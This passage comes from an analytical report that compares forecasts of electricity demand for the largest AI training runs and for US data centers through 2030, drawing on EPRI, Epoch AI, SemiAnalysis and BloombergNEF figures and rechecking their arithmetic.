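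| Run length | 1.26x to 1.5x | 1.1x to 1.2x |
| Power (result) | 2.2x | 2.6x (2.2x to 2.9x) |

### Computation

The 4.2x rate applies to models that were among the largest when they came out. Before 2018, computation grew faster, at 6.7 times a year.

EPRI expects the rate to hold mainly because it has held through several changes that might have ended it. Around 2020, language models replaced image recognition models as the largest. Each year, better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third of the previous year's level, and developers have used the savings to train better models instead of smaller ones. In early 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek attracted attention for training models with about a tenth of the computation of comparable American ones, but the large US cloud companies still announced substantial increases in AI investment.

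The range of 3.6 to 4.9 is a 90 percent confidence interval for the past growth rate. It doesn't account for future changes in that rate, so EPRI calls the extrapolation to 2030 a simplification. Growth this fast has to slow eventually, "almost certainly by the 2030s".

Cost could slow this growth. The cost of training the largest models had grown 2.4 times a year, and xAI's Colossus had cost about $7 billion. Five more years at that rate would raise the cost of one cluster to about $560 billion (calculated here). At Diamandis' price of $50 billion per gigawatt, 4 to 16 GW would cost $200 billion to $800 billion (also calculated here), so the power forecast and the cost trend are roughly consistent.

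### Efficiency and run length

The paper uses two datasets to estimate how fast the energy efficiency of AI chips improves, and they give different rates. Nine widely used AI chips released since 2019 improved by 40 percent a year, with a confidence interval of 30 to 60 percent. A broader set of 47 chips from 2010 to 2023 improved by 26 percent a year, with an interval of 23 to 29 percent. The paper uses the average, 33 percent, because the smaller set is more relevant but the larger one is more reliable. Gains in recent chips vary too widely to show which rate is right. Nvidia's B200 is 62 percent more efficient than the H100, released two years earlier, a gain of 27 percent a year. Google's sixth-generation TPU is 67 percent more efficient than a model released little more than a year before it.

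The upper figure of 52 percent adds a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. On paper this doubles the computation per watt once, and the paper spreads the doubling over five years:

**1.33 × 2^(1/5) ≈ 1.52**

EPRI doubts that developers will get the full doubling in practice, because less precise arithmetic can make training less effective. Developers may also use the faster arithmetic to train with more computation, in which case it would save no power.

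The paper assumes no efficiency gains outside the chips. Even eliminating all the power that servers use for anything else would save only as much as two or three years of normal progress in chip efficiency.

The paper's largest departure from past trends is in run length. Among notable models, runs have become 26 percent longer each year since 2010, and among the ten largest, about 50 percent longer each year since 2018. Many recent runs have taken about 100 days, and the longest disclosed run, for Falcon-180B, took 180. EPRI expects runs to lengthen by only 10 to 20 percent a year, because companies that release a new model every few months can't wait a year for a run to finish. At that rate, a 100-day run in 2025 would grow to 160 to 250 days in 2030 (calculated here).

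### From 80 megawatts to 4 to 16 gigawatts

A Monte Carlo simulation combines the three rates. It draws a random value for each from its range, calculates the resulting growth in power, and repeats this many times. The median result is 2.6 times a year, and 80 percent of the results lie between 2.2 and 2.9. The median is easy to check with the middle of each range:

**4.2 / (1.42 × 1.15) ≈ 2.6**

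Power would grow 3.3-fold a year if all three rates were at the end of their range that gives the most growth, and 2.0-fold if all three were at the opposite end (both calculated here). The simulation produces few results that extreme because it varies the three rates independently.

EPRI estimated the starting point from a trend line because the power of only a few of the largest runs is known. The line was fitted to models released since 2012 that were among the five largest when they came out. It passes through the middle of that group, and the largest run is normally above the middle, so You and Owen raised the line by 0.84 standard deviations, which corresponds to the 80th percentile. The raised line reaches about 80 MW at the beginning of 2025.

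The main text of the paper rounds this to "around 100 MW", but the published range follows only from 80:

**80 MW × 2.2^5 ≈ 4 GW**

**80 MW × 2.9^5 ≈ 16 GW**

Three years of growth instead of five give the forecast for 2028. These are the unrounded values, calculated here:

| Growth per year | Start of 2025 | Start of 2028 | Start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2x | 80 MW | 0.85 GW | 4.1 GW |
| 2.6x | 80 MW | 1.4 GW | 9.5 GW |
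| 2.9x | 80 MW | 2.0 GW | 16.4 GW |

So the range of 4 to 16 gigawatts is for the beginning of 2030, and a forecast for the end of that year would be two to three times as high.

Grok 3's cluster needed 150 MW, almost twice the baseline. Starting from 150 MW would give 8 to 31 GW (calculated here). That would be a better forecast if Grok 3 was typical of record-setting runs, but it may have been ahead of the trend. GPT-4, at 22 MW, was about 14 percent above the raised line when it came out, while Grok 3 was about 70 percent above it (calculated here). Starting from Grok 3 could therefore build one company's unusually fast construction into the 2030 figure. Still, the forecast is supposed to describe the largest run, and both record-setting runs were above the line, so 4 GW looks low as the bottom of the range, at least if growth continues.

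### When runs stop getting longer

The forecast has power growing faster than the past rate of 2.2 times a year because of run length. If computation grows 4.2 times a year and efficiency 1.33 times, runs would have to get 44 percent longer every year to keep power growth at 2.2 times. A 100-day run would grow to more than 400 days within four years (the 44 percent and 400-day figures are calculated here).

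EPRI cites a limit of 14 to 15 months, which comes from Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run*. A developer who wants the best possible model by a certain date can start now, or wait for better chips and algorithms and train for less time. Waiting a month brings the same percentage improvement however long the run is, but the lost month is a smaller part of a long run than of a short one. Beyond a certain length, it is better to start later. If chips and algorithms improve smoothly, that length in years is

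**longest run = 1 / ln(hardware gain × algorithmic gain)**

where both gains are yearly factors. In a later calculation, Epoch AI used gains of 1.35 for hardware, measured in computing per dollar, and 3 for algorithms. The formula then gives 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which is also Epoch AI's result. The confidence interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

A limit of 14 to 15 months would require chips and algorithms together to improve by a factor of only about 2.3 a year (calculated here), compared with 4 in the later calculation. Elsewhere in the paper, EPRI cites a threefold yearly gain from algorithms alone, so a limit of 9 months fits its figures better than 14 or 15.

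Both limits assume that a developer can add new chips during a run. Epoch AI found that the best run length would be less than three months without such upgrades. Runs of 100 days or more suggest that this stricter limit does not constrain developers.

The shorter limit hardly changes the result for 2030. To go from 100 days to 8.6 months in five years, runs would have to lengthen by 21 percent a year, just above the paper's upper assumption. But they would stop lengthening abruptly when they reached the limit. Epoch AI finds that runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year since 2020 and expects them to reach the limit around May 2027, though it could be any time from August 2025 to September 2029. If computation stayed on trend, power would grow about 2.1 times a year until then and 3 times a year afterwards (the growth rates are calculated here, with efficiency in the middle of its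 range). Forecasts of power for 2028 would be too high, and the gap would close in the following years.

You and Owen are not sure that computation would stay on trend if run length grew more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in computation since 2018, and developers may not make up for the loss with bigger clusters. The high end of the forecast assumes that run length grows by only 10 percent a year, and EPRI calls it debatable whether computation would keep growing fourfold a year in that case. EPRI sees less of a problem if run length grows by 20 percent a year.

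For readers who share this doubt, the paper offers a second forecast, in which power keeps growing at its past rate of 2.2 times a year and reaches 4 GW, the low end of the first forecast. If efficiency and run length are in the middle of their ranges, computation would then grow 3.6 times a year, and the largest run in 2030 would use a little less than half the computation that the 4.2x trend predicts (calculated here).

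The argument for the faster forecast is that computation may grow only as fast as developers can prepare larger datasets and run the preliminary experiments that larger runs need. Developers may therefore aim for about four times as much computation each year and buy whatever clusters they need. They seem to have room to do that, since Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, reports that final training runs took less than a quarter of research and development spending on computing at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Such a company could enlarge its biggest run considerably by moving chips from experiments, without waiting for a new data center. It would have to value the bigger model more than the experiments, though, and in Dean's scenario the leading company values the experiments more.

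Data on AI supercomputers point to slower growth. Their power capacity has grown 1.95 times a year. Dividing the annual growth in their computing speed (2.5 times) by the annual efficiency gain (1.33 times) gives a similar rate of 1.88. EPRI describes these rates as roughly consistent with its baseline forecast, but the difference compounds over five years. Starting from 80 MW, these rates give only about 2 GW in 2030 (calculated here). The 9 GW extrapolation from the same data is higher only because it starts from Colossus at 300 MW.

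Supercomputer data measure clusters directly, so they don't require an estimate of how long training runs lasted. But some of the machines are used for scientific research and never train a commercial model. The dataset also can't reflect a future in which runs stop getting longer and developers add more hardware to compensate.

### Reasoning models

The paper appeared when developers were changing how they trained models. Until late 2024, nearly all training computation went to pre-training on large collections of data. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, get much of their ability from post-training, which follows pre-training, and from using more computation while answering. Many people in the industry concluded that training runs would stop growing.

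EPRI thought it was too early to predict this. Training for reasoning also improves with scale, so companies could scale it up instead if pre-training stalled. The more computation a model uses to answer, the more a company gains from training a better model that needs less. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had said that pre-training and training for reasoning complement each other.

A month later, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) described a setback for the trend. GPT-5 was probably the first model in OpenAI's main series to use less computation in its final run than its predecessor. Reasoning techniques had let developers match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In the article's illustration, which holds post-training at $2 million, the new methods cut the pre-training needed for the same performance from $200 million to $20 million.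 OpenAI could have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but with competitors close behind, it didn't have time for the additional experiments and specialized data this would have required.

In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training computation. The 4.2x trend still held because it is based on the largest models, and some of those, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, were not among the best.

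Epoch AI still expected growth to resume. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training computation tenfold every four months. This adds little to the total while post-training is 1 percent of it, but within about a year post-training would use as much computation as pre-training, and further growth would again require larger runs. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more computation than GPT-4.5. It also noted that such predictions are hard to check because the total is not clearly defined. If a developer uses a large model to generate training data for a small one, the small model's total might or might not include the computation that went into the large one.

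This makes the paper's power forecast most doubtful in its first years, because developers may have enough chips for a training run that stays on trend and choose not to do it. Post-training could come to use most of the compute within five years, but only if it keeps improving models at much larger scale.

### Finding the power

The growth rates don't account for limits on power supply. At 16 GW, one run would need more than 1 percent of US generating capacity and about 80 percent of the roughly 20 GW that all US data centers used on average in 2023. EPRI checks its forecast against companies' plans instead of modeling power plants and grid connections. As of August 2025, those plans included a 1.2 GW site for OpenAI in Abilene, a 2.2 GW campus for Anthropic in Indiana and a campus in the United Arab Emirates that might reach 5 GW. These plans suggested single sites of 1 GW or more in 2026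 or 2027 and of 2 to 5 GW by 2030.

The plans support the lower part of the range but provide little evidence about the rest. They are also plans for buildings, which a company may never fill with a single run. For example, Amazon's Indiana campus could host one enormous run, but Amazon may use it for smaller models or for serving customers if runs of that size turn out to be unnecessary.

The campus has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts it at 1,037 MW of critical IT power in November 2026, the most of any site it tracks. Adding the usual allowance for cooling at Amazon's sites gives about 1.2 GW of facility power (calculated here), already enough for the low end of the 2028 forecast. Even the low end of the 2030 forecast would need a site larger than any that Epoch AI lists as planned, or several sites together.

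EPRI considers training across several sites feasible. Google trained Gemini 1.5 in data centers in more than one metropolitan area, and it has reportedly built clusters whose sites are 15 to 50 miles apart. Companies still plan very large single sites, perhaps because using several adds delays and cabling, or because they have not run out of places with good grid connections. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* describes a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, which Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov outlined in October 2025. They expected developers to build sites of several gigawatts before spreading a run this widely.

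Distributed training reduces the demand on any one local grid, but it doesn't increase the supply of chips. Leading developers have so far grown faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of its output. Epoch AI notes that once they have most of that output, their growth will depend on total production. Production would then have to speed up to maintain their pace, when AI investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Because past growth includes the years when developers' share was rising, extrapolating from it in effect assumes that their share can keep rising.

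Epoch AI's researchers no longer worry much about electricity supply. Four of them, including You, argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that existing trends in computation, investment and energy can continue to 2030. It lists chip or energy shortages, a change in investors' mood and strict regulation as possible causes of a slowdown.

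### Total AI power in the United States

The paper also forecasts that power for all AI in the United States will grow from 5 GW to more than 50 GW by 2030. It starts from 10 GW worldwide in 2025, applies four growth rates and assigns half of each result to the United States.

| Method | Growth per year | World, 2030 | United States, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of installed Nvidia computing, divided by efficiency gains | 64% | 120 GW | 60 GW |
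| Rapid expansion of chip production | 70% | 140 GW | 70 GW |
| Cloud companies' investment keeps growing as in 2025 | 40% | 100 GW | 50 GW |
| Bloomberg Intelligence's forecast of that investment | 5% | 60 GW | 30 GW |

In the two investment methods, the percentage is the yearly growth in spending. The third result looks too low for its method. EPRI says it added 14 GW of new capacity in 2025 and 40 percent more each year through 2029, which with the original 10 GW comes to 163 GW, not 100 (calculated here). The fourth method shows how strongly capacity depends on investment. Capacity would increase sixfold even if spending hardly grew after 2025, because a single year's investment of $371 billion already paid for about as much capacity as existed.

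Both investment methods assume that a dollar will keep buying the same amount of power. EPRI reasons that chips' computing per watt improves by about 40 percent a year and their computing per dollar by 30 percent, so these gains roughly cancel out. At those rates, each gigawatt would become about 8 percent more expensive every year (calculated here), whereas the figures in Aschenbrenner's table require the price per gigawatt to fall.

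The total also limits how large a single run can plausibly be. EPRI cites a forecast that all training runs in 2030 will together use about five times as much computation as the largest one. If power use follows the same ratio, a largest run of 4 GW implies 20 GW for all training, well within the US total of 50 GW. A largest run of 16 GW implies 80 GW for training alone (both figures are calculated here). The top of the single-run range therefore requires either a US total much larger than 50 GW or a large part of the training to take place abroad.

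### Newer figures from Epoch AI

In a July 2026 overview for Epoch AI, Ostrovsky wrote that training one of the largest models could require 10 GW by the end of the decade if trends continue. This sentence is the closest thing to an update of the single-run forecast. The figure is very close to the 9.5 GW that the 2025 paper's median growth rate produces, but Ostrovsky gives no range or calculation.

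Epoch AI has revised several of the inputs:

| Input | 2025 paper | Newer figure |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of training computation | 4.2x a year since 2018 | 5x a year since 2020 |
| Growth of training cost | 2.4x a year | 3.5x a year |
| Energy efficiency | 1.33x to 1.52x a year | about 1.4x a year |
| Power of all AI worldwide | 10 GW in 2025 | about 30 GW at the end of 2025 |
| US share | 50 percent | 72 percent of computing delivered since 2022 |

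The rates for computation and cost are from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Replacing only the 4.2x rate with 5x would raise the forecast for 2030 to between 12 and 37 GW (calculated here). There are good reasons to keep 4.2x. The 5x rate covers only language models and begins in 2020, so it measures mostly the same years in a different way and is not a sign that growth has accelerated. Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence interval for the 5x rate, 4x to 6x, also includes the older figure. The newer cost trend makes the higher forecast harder to believe as well, since five years of growth at 3.5x a year would raise the cost from Colossus' $7 billion to $3.7 trillion (calculated here).

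Very little of the recent evidence concerns actual training runs. Epoch AI's summary of its findings in 2026 still lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5e26 FLOP. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* charts the power of record-setting runs from the same database up to August 2026, and the highest value is just over 100 MW. Developers may have done larger runs without disclosing enough for anyone to estimate their size.

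The figures for total power have changed far more. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide AI capacity reached about 30 GW in the last quarter of 2025, about three times the paper's starting value for that year. Even the method that adds the most capacity in 2025, based on continued growth in cloud companies' investment, would have given only 24 GW by then (calculated here). The assumption that half of the capacity is in the United States was also too low. EPRI had noted that 75 percent of known AI supercomputer capacity was there, but chose 50 percent because data from other countries, especially China, were incomplete. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

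With those two corrections, US capacity was roughly 22 GW at the end of 2025 (calculated here), more than four times the paper's 5 GW. Ostrovsky now says US AI data centers could reach 100 GW by the end of the decade, twice the earlier forecast. A 16 GW run, the top of the single-run range, would be 16 percent of that total, compared with 32 percent of the old one. It would therefore fit more easily into the country's AI capacity, though no known run has moved toward that size.

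## SemiAnalysis: counting data centers site by site

The research firm SemiAnalysis builds its forecast from individual data centers, whereas EPRI used companies' building plans only to check a forecast based on growth rates. SemiAnalysis estimates each data center's megawatts in each quarter, adds up the sites, and compares the total with the power that expected chip shipments would need. This produces a forecast of capacity for a company, a country or the world, but not the size of the largest training run, which depends on how much of that capacity one developer can and wants to combine.

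### From county records to megawatts

SemiAnalysis says its current *Datacenter Industry Model* lists more than 5,000 sites and 200 companies, with forecasts to 2032. As of March 2024, the firm had tracked about 3,500 sites, all in North America, and had taken its totals for other regions from another research company.

A new site usually appears first in county records, as a land purchase, a zoning change or a permit application. Satellite images then show when builders break ground and put up the steel. Once the roof is on, analysts can estimate the intended capacity from the cooling equipment and backup generators, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024), for example, describes cooling towers and water pipes that could remove almost 200 MW of heat from three Google buildings. Utility filings and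 public records requests help establish when the power arrives.

For the other half of the model, SemiAnalysis estimates chip shipments to more than 50 companies and multiplies them by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power for servers and networking. If a company's chips need more power than its sites will have, some chips will sit idle unless the company finds more space. There is also a lag between a data center's opening and the day its chips run, according to a note on a SemiAnalysis chart from September 2025.

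The count depends heavily on which announcements the analysts believe. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) consider a project past its riskiest phase once it has at least two of three things: land, a source of power and permits. In April 2026, the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 GW, nearly five times the state's record demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues dismiss 311 GW of that as phantom demand.

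SemiAnalysis's free articles give national totals and some worked examples. The firm sells its site lists and quarterly figures in a workbook, separately from its newsletter. The workbook also shows how much of OpenAI's and Anthropic's capacity in each building is for training and how much is for serving users, which would be better evidence about the largest clusters than anything in the free articles. An outsider can redo EPRI's calculation but not SemiAnalysis's, and the firm doesn't fully disclose its methods.

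SemiAnalysis sells to large cloud companies, makers of chips and data center equipment, and investors. These customers can lose a lot of money if the figures are wrong, so the firm has good reason to be accurate. But its free articles also advertise the workbook, and they often recount predictions that proved right and rarely mention any that didn't. Equipment makers and many investors also gain when others expect growth.

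### The March 2024 forecast: 80 GW for AI by 2028

In March 2024, Patel and colleagues expected AI to need about 40 GW of critical IT power worldwide in 2026, out of 96 GW for all data centers. Other forecasts were much lower. The International Energy Agency's forecast for AI in 2026 amounted to about 10 GW, which Patel and colleagues expected AI to pass by early 2025.

SemiAnalysis's figures for 2028 are known through Anthropic, which cited roughly 80 GW worldwide, including 56 GW in the United States, to support its own estimate of US needs. The original worldwide figure may be slightly higher, because a table in *Energy Is All You Need*, an essay on a personal website, matches the published totals for 2023 and 2026 and gives 85 GW for 2028. The US share of 70 percent is close to Epoch AI's later finding that 72 percent of the world's AI computing since 2022 had gone to the United States.

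To add cooling and other overhead, the table multiplies these figures by 1.25, the ratio in a worked example by Patel and colleagues, and by 1.3, the limit that most new AI data centers aim to stay under (calculated here):

| 2028 | Critical IT power | Peak facility power |
|---|---|---|
| World | 80 GW | 100 to 104 GW |
| United States | 56 GW | 70 to 73 GW |

The world figure is then only 11 to 15 percent below RAND's 117 GW for the same year (also calculated here).

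Average consumption is another quantity. In the worked example, the equipment uses 80 percent of its rated power on average, so 80 GW of critical IT power would draw an average of 80 × 0.8 × 1.25 = 80 GW from the grid (calculated here). The two figures happen to be equal in this example, which makes them easy to confuse.

The 2024 forecast shows what the chips would need, but Patel and colleagues doubted that construction would keep up. They wrote that the actual buildout would be less smooth than their chart and predicted a "real power crunch".

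### The 2026 forecast: 84 GW in a single year

*US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that the US data center buildout will grow from "+21GW in 2026 to +84GW by 2030". It doesn't state whether these figures are yearly additions or running totals, and the 2030 total would be much larger if they are yearly additions.

The rest of their article makes sense only if the figures are yearly additions. If 84 GW were the total for 2026 to 2030, with 21 GW of it in 2026, the other four years would average about 16 GW (calculated here), and construction would be slowing down. Yet Ontiveros and colleagues call the buildout a record and expect the market for on-site power equipment at data centers to pass 50 GW a year by 2029. On-site plants need some spare capacity, but not three times what the new data centers could use. Ontiveros and colleagues also expect the grid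 to gain about 15 GW of dependable capacity a year, rising to more than 20 GW, so it could come close to supplying 16 GW a year by itself.

If the yearly additions grow at a steady rate from 21 to 84 GW, they add up to about 236 GW over the five years (calculated here). The total covers all data centers, not only those for AI. The underlying chart shows "gross power demand", which suggests the figure includes cooling, unlike the 2024 forecast.

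*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites earlier SemiAnalysis data in which a little over 80 GW of US capacity in development could open by 2030. In the newer forecast, about that much opens in 2030 alone.

### Power plants next to the data centers

Ontiveros and colleagues expect well over half of new US data centers from 2028 on to run on "behind-the-meter" power, meaning generators on site instead of the public grid. They calculate that in 2027 the grid's capacity will fall below peak demand plus the reserves that operators must hold. In PJM, the grid that serves Northern Virginia, the latest auction left a reserve of 14.4 percent, about 6.5 GW short of the 20 percent target.

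New power plants won't close the gap soon. US companies will add less than 10 GW of gas plants to the grid in each of 2026 and 2027. They will also add more than 20 GW each of solar and batteries per year, but grid planners count only a small part of this as dependable. Solar plants all produce during about the same hours, so each new one helps less than the last. Four-hour batteries don't help much once the remaining risk is longer shortages.

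On-site power plants can start up in 2027 or 2028, while grid connections often slip toward 2030. The traditional disadvantage of on-site plants was the cost of enough spare equipment to match the grid's reliability, but AI companies now require less reliability. Many of Meta's own AI data centers have no backup generators and aim for only 99 percent uptime, which allows about 88 hours of outages a year (calculated here).

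The wait for the largest gas turbines had reached six years by 2026, but Ontiveros and colleagues report that developers got around the shortage far more easily than many had feared. Companies such as Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, and Wärtsilä, which makes engines, supplied much of the equipment instead. This also weakens one objection to Aschenbrenner's plan to power a cluster with gas.

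### Other forecasts of US capacity

Other forecasters have also raised their numbers, though not as far. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) puts installed US capacity at 118 GW in 2030, up 52 percent from its forecast seven months earlier (about 78 GW, calculated here), mainly because developers had announced another 101 GW of projects in the meantime. S&P Global projects growth from 62 GW in March 2026 to 152 GW in 2030.

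EPRI forecasts electricity use by all data centers separately from the size of the largest run. In *Powering Intelligence 2026*, Wilson, Blanford and colleagues (2026) expect data centers to use 9 to 17 percent of US electricity by 2030, up from 4 to 5 percent today. That range is 60 percent higher than in EPRI's previous scenarios. It implies roughly 55 to 140 GW of capacity (calculated here), using Aschenbrenner's figure of 4,250 terawatt-hours for all US electricity and assuming that data centers use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average. Total US consumption will probably be higher by 2030, which would raise both ends of the capacity range.

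| Forecast from 2026 | What it measures | United States in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Ontiveros and colleagues | Yearly additions, gross power | 84 GW in 2030, about 236 GW from 2026 to 2030 |
| S&P Global | Total capacity | 152 GW |
| BloombergNEF | Installed capacity | 118 GW |
| Wilson and colleagues | Share of electricity | 9 to 17 percent, or roughly 55 to 140 GW |

SemiAnalysis therefore expects the United States to add twice as much in five years as BloombergNEF expects it to have in total. Most of the disagreement seems to concern on-site power. BloombergNEF estimates that the US grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data center demand in one year. If that rate doesn't improve, BloombergNEF's forecast requires 48 GW of on-site gas plants by 2035. Ontiveros and colleagues expect developers to buy more than 48 GW of on-site power equipment every year by 2029.

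BloombergNEF has good reasons for caution. Developers have announced 124 GW of on-site gas plants for data centers, but BloombergNEF could find target dates for only 56 percent of that capacity. It also found that companies that have never built a data center are behind 52 of the 100 largest US data center projects, and that those 52 total 87 GW. The large cloud companies take 5.3 years to develop a site and others take 8.4, so a typical project that starts now would miss 2030.

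BloombergNEF also calculated how much data center capacity expected sales of AI chips would require if nothing else limited construction. In that scenario the United States adds 207 GW between 2023 and 2033, 63 GW more than BloombergNEF thinks developers will build by then. The SemiAnalysis forecast is higher than this unconstrained scenario, though it also includes data centers that don't run AI. The 84 GW is therefore safer to treat as what developers will want in 2030 than as what they will finish.

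### Are half of the 2026 projects late?

In April 2026, Bloomberg reported figures from the research company Sightline Climate, which expected about 12 GW of US data centers to open that year but found only 5 GW under construction. Other news outlets turned this into headlines that developers had delayed or canceled half of the year's capacity.

Knuhtsen and colleagues replied in June that their own forecast had hardly changed. Over the previous six months, they had revised the capacity they expected in North America at the end of 2026 by about 1 percent for sites that large cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5 percent for sites that other developers build and rent out.

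Knuhtsen and colleagues attribute the difference to which projects Sightline counted. By their estimate, the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction. Many of the projects reported as late had never been likely to open in 2026. One developer had announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with the first 300 MW due that year, but satellite images show no sign of construction. They leave such projects out or expect them in 2028 or later.

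They also describe delays. In New Jersey, the developer of a site for the cloud company Nebius promised 100 MW by the end of 2025 but had delivered about 25 MW by mid-December. A much larger campus in New Mexico, which Oracle is developing for OpenAI's Stargate project, depends on a new gas pipeline. The state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and federal regulators then opened a full review of the route. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect 2029.

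The reply is convincing about the headlines, since a list of announcements is a poor guide to what will open within months. It is weaker evidence that the firm's own forecasts are accurate, because a forecast can be wrong even if it is revised only slightly. When the firm made its small revisions, most of the capacity due at the end of 2026 was already under construction. For 2030, there is often no construction to photograph yet. Delays also matter more for the largest training run than for total capacity. If one giant campus opens two years late, national capacity barely changes, but the developer that planned to train its largest model there has to wait or train elsewhere.

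### SpaceX and 10 GW in 2027

*SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) applies the method to a single company. Elon Musk had told SpaceX's investors that the company would "conservatively" add 6 to 8 GW of data centers in 2027. Ontiveros and colleagues think this is realistic, and expect SpaceX to grow from 2 GW at the end of 2026 to about 10 GW a year later.

They base their argument mainly on the speed of construction. The first 300 MW of Colossus took 122 days to build. A newer building, nicknamed MiniHard, started going up in March 2026 and would likely reach 450 to 500 MW about five months later. The power plant that SpaceX built nearby in Southaven went from 27 turbines to 69 between February and July, and its capacity grew from about 495 MW to more than 1.2 GW.

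By this report's calculations, eight more gigawatts would take at least 16 buildings the size of MiniHard and about 450 turbines like those at Southaven. SpaceX could build many of them at once, but it would have to find land, gas and offices willing to issue permits in many places. Ontiveros and colleagues believe there are more than enough options, but they have listed them only for subscribers, so other readers can't judge this step, which is the most important in the argument.

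At their price of $50 billion per gigawatt, the cost would be around $400 billion (calculated here). They expect Nvidia to help with financing and AI companies to pay $30 billion to $50 billion a year to rent a gigawatt. At those rents, repaying the investment would take 12 to 20 months, not less than a year as they write. At the ordinary rent they use elsewhere, $12 billion a year per gigawatt, it would take more than four years (both periods calculated here).

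SpaceX can charge so much more because very few large clusters are available within months. Its existing customers can cancel with 90 days' notice, so they could leave once cheaper capacity opens. If US construction grows as fast as SemiAnalysis expects, they could leave before SpaceX has earned its money back.

Ontiveros and colleagues assume that SpaceX rents out half of the 8 GW it adds in 2027 and keeps the other 4 GW for training by its Grok and Cursor teams. That is twice the top of EPRI's range for the largest run in 2028, but the two teams would have to share it, and they also need computing for experiments and smaller models. SpaceX could therefore come close to the forecast without any single run using more than 2 GW.

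### Joining campuses for one run

Most developers have capacity spread over many sites and can't automatically use all of it for one model. In ordinary training, groups of chips each work on a share of the data, then average their results before any of them continues. Every chip waits for the slowest, so one chip that runs 10 percent slow delays the whole run by 10 percent. Distance adds to the wait, because a signal through optical fiber takes 43 milliseconds to cross the United States and return.

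In September 2024, Patel and colleagues thought that training at a single site was reaching its limits and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already preparing to use several. They expected developers to exchange results often within a campus, less often between campuses up to 100 km apart, and least often between regions. The campuses could differ in size. One with 75,000 chips could process three quarters as much data per step as one with 100,000, and its results would get three quarters as much weight when the campuses' results were averaged.

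They also checked whether the cables could carry the data. A model with 100 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), many times their figure for GPT-4, takes up 400 terabytes. They thought campuses in one region could be linked at 5 petabits per second, which would move the whole model in 0.64 seconds. They assumed 1 petabit per second between regions, at which the transfer would take 3.2 seconds (calculated here).

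The mathematics is harder, because the campuses' copies of the model drift further apart the longer they train separately. Patel and colleagues considered merging these copies an unsolved problem for the largest models. Developers had trained all the leading models of the time with the ordinary method, which keeps every chip synchronized.

Google was the furthest ahead. It was building one group of campuses in Iowa and Nebraska and another in Ohio, and each group would reach about 1 GW by 2025 or 2026. Patel and colleagues thought Google could link the two groups to train one model with several gigawatts. Meta planned something similar on a smaller scale for Prometheus, its 1 GW cluster in Ohio. SemiAnalysis lists training across several campuses as part of that cluster's design.

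Microsoft has since built a network of this kind. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a direct connection between two sites about 1,000 km apart. In *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*, Ontiveros, Patel and Xie (2025) put the network's speed at more than 300 terabits per second and said it could expand beyond 10 petabits per second. They also sketched a hypothetical 5 GW cluster spread over several sites. At 300 terabits per second, transferring the 100-trillion-parameter model would take about 11 seconds (calculated here), which is acceptable only if the sites exchange results infrequently.

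A company's plans can also change substantially after its buildings are visible, as Microsoft's did. Patel and colleagues had expected Microsoft and OpenAI to be the first with a multi-gigawatt computing system. Microsoft then paused more than 3.5 GW of capacity due by 2028, and OpenAI took the first $100 billion Stargate contract to Oracle in Abilene. SemiAnalysis noticed the pause in December 2024, months after Microsoft had stopped leasing.

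Developers may not need long-distance training for some time. Ontiveros and colleagues report that many leading developers are planning campuses of more than 5 GW in Texas with their own power plants, though they think only a few of the proposals are real. One such campus would be enough for a run at the low end of EPRI's 4 to 16 GW range, but a run at the high end would still need several.

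## How the forecasts' early steps compare with 2025 and 2026

By late 2026, the largest AI data centers and the leading companies' fleets had grown about as fast as the forecasts expected, and in some cases faster. The largest training runs seem to have fallen behind the forecasts, but this is much less certain because developers have disclosed little about them since early 2025.

The computing power a company can put into one training run is limited by its fleet, or by a single site if it doesn't link campuses. Only the run itself shows how much of that computing power the company chose to use.

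### The largest sites

Situational Awareness forecast that the largest cluster of 2026 would have 1 million H100e and need 1 GW. Two data centers had that many H100e by November 23, 2026, according to Epoch AI. The last column was calculated for this report.

| Site | H100e | Critical IT power | IT power per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | 845 W |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 809 W |
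| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 1,268 W |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 770,000 | 676 MW | 878 W |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 769,000 | 636 MW | 827 W |

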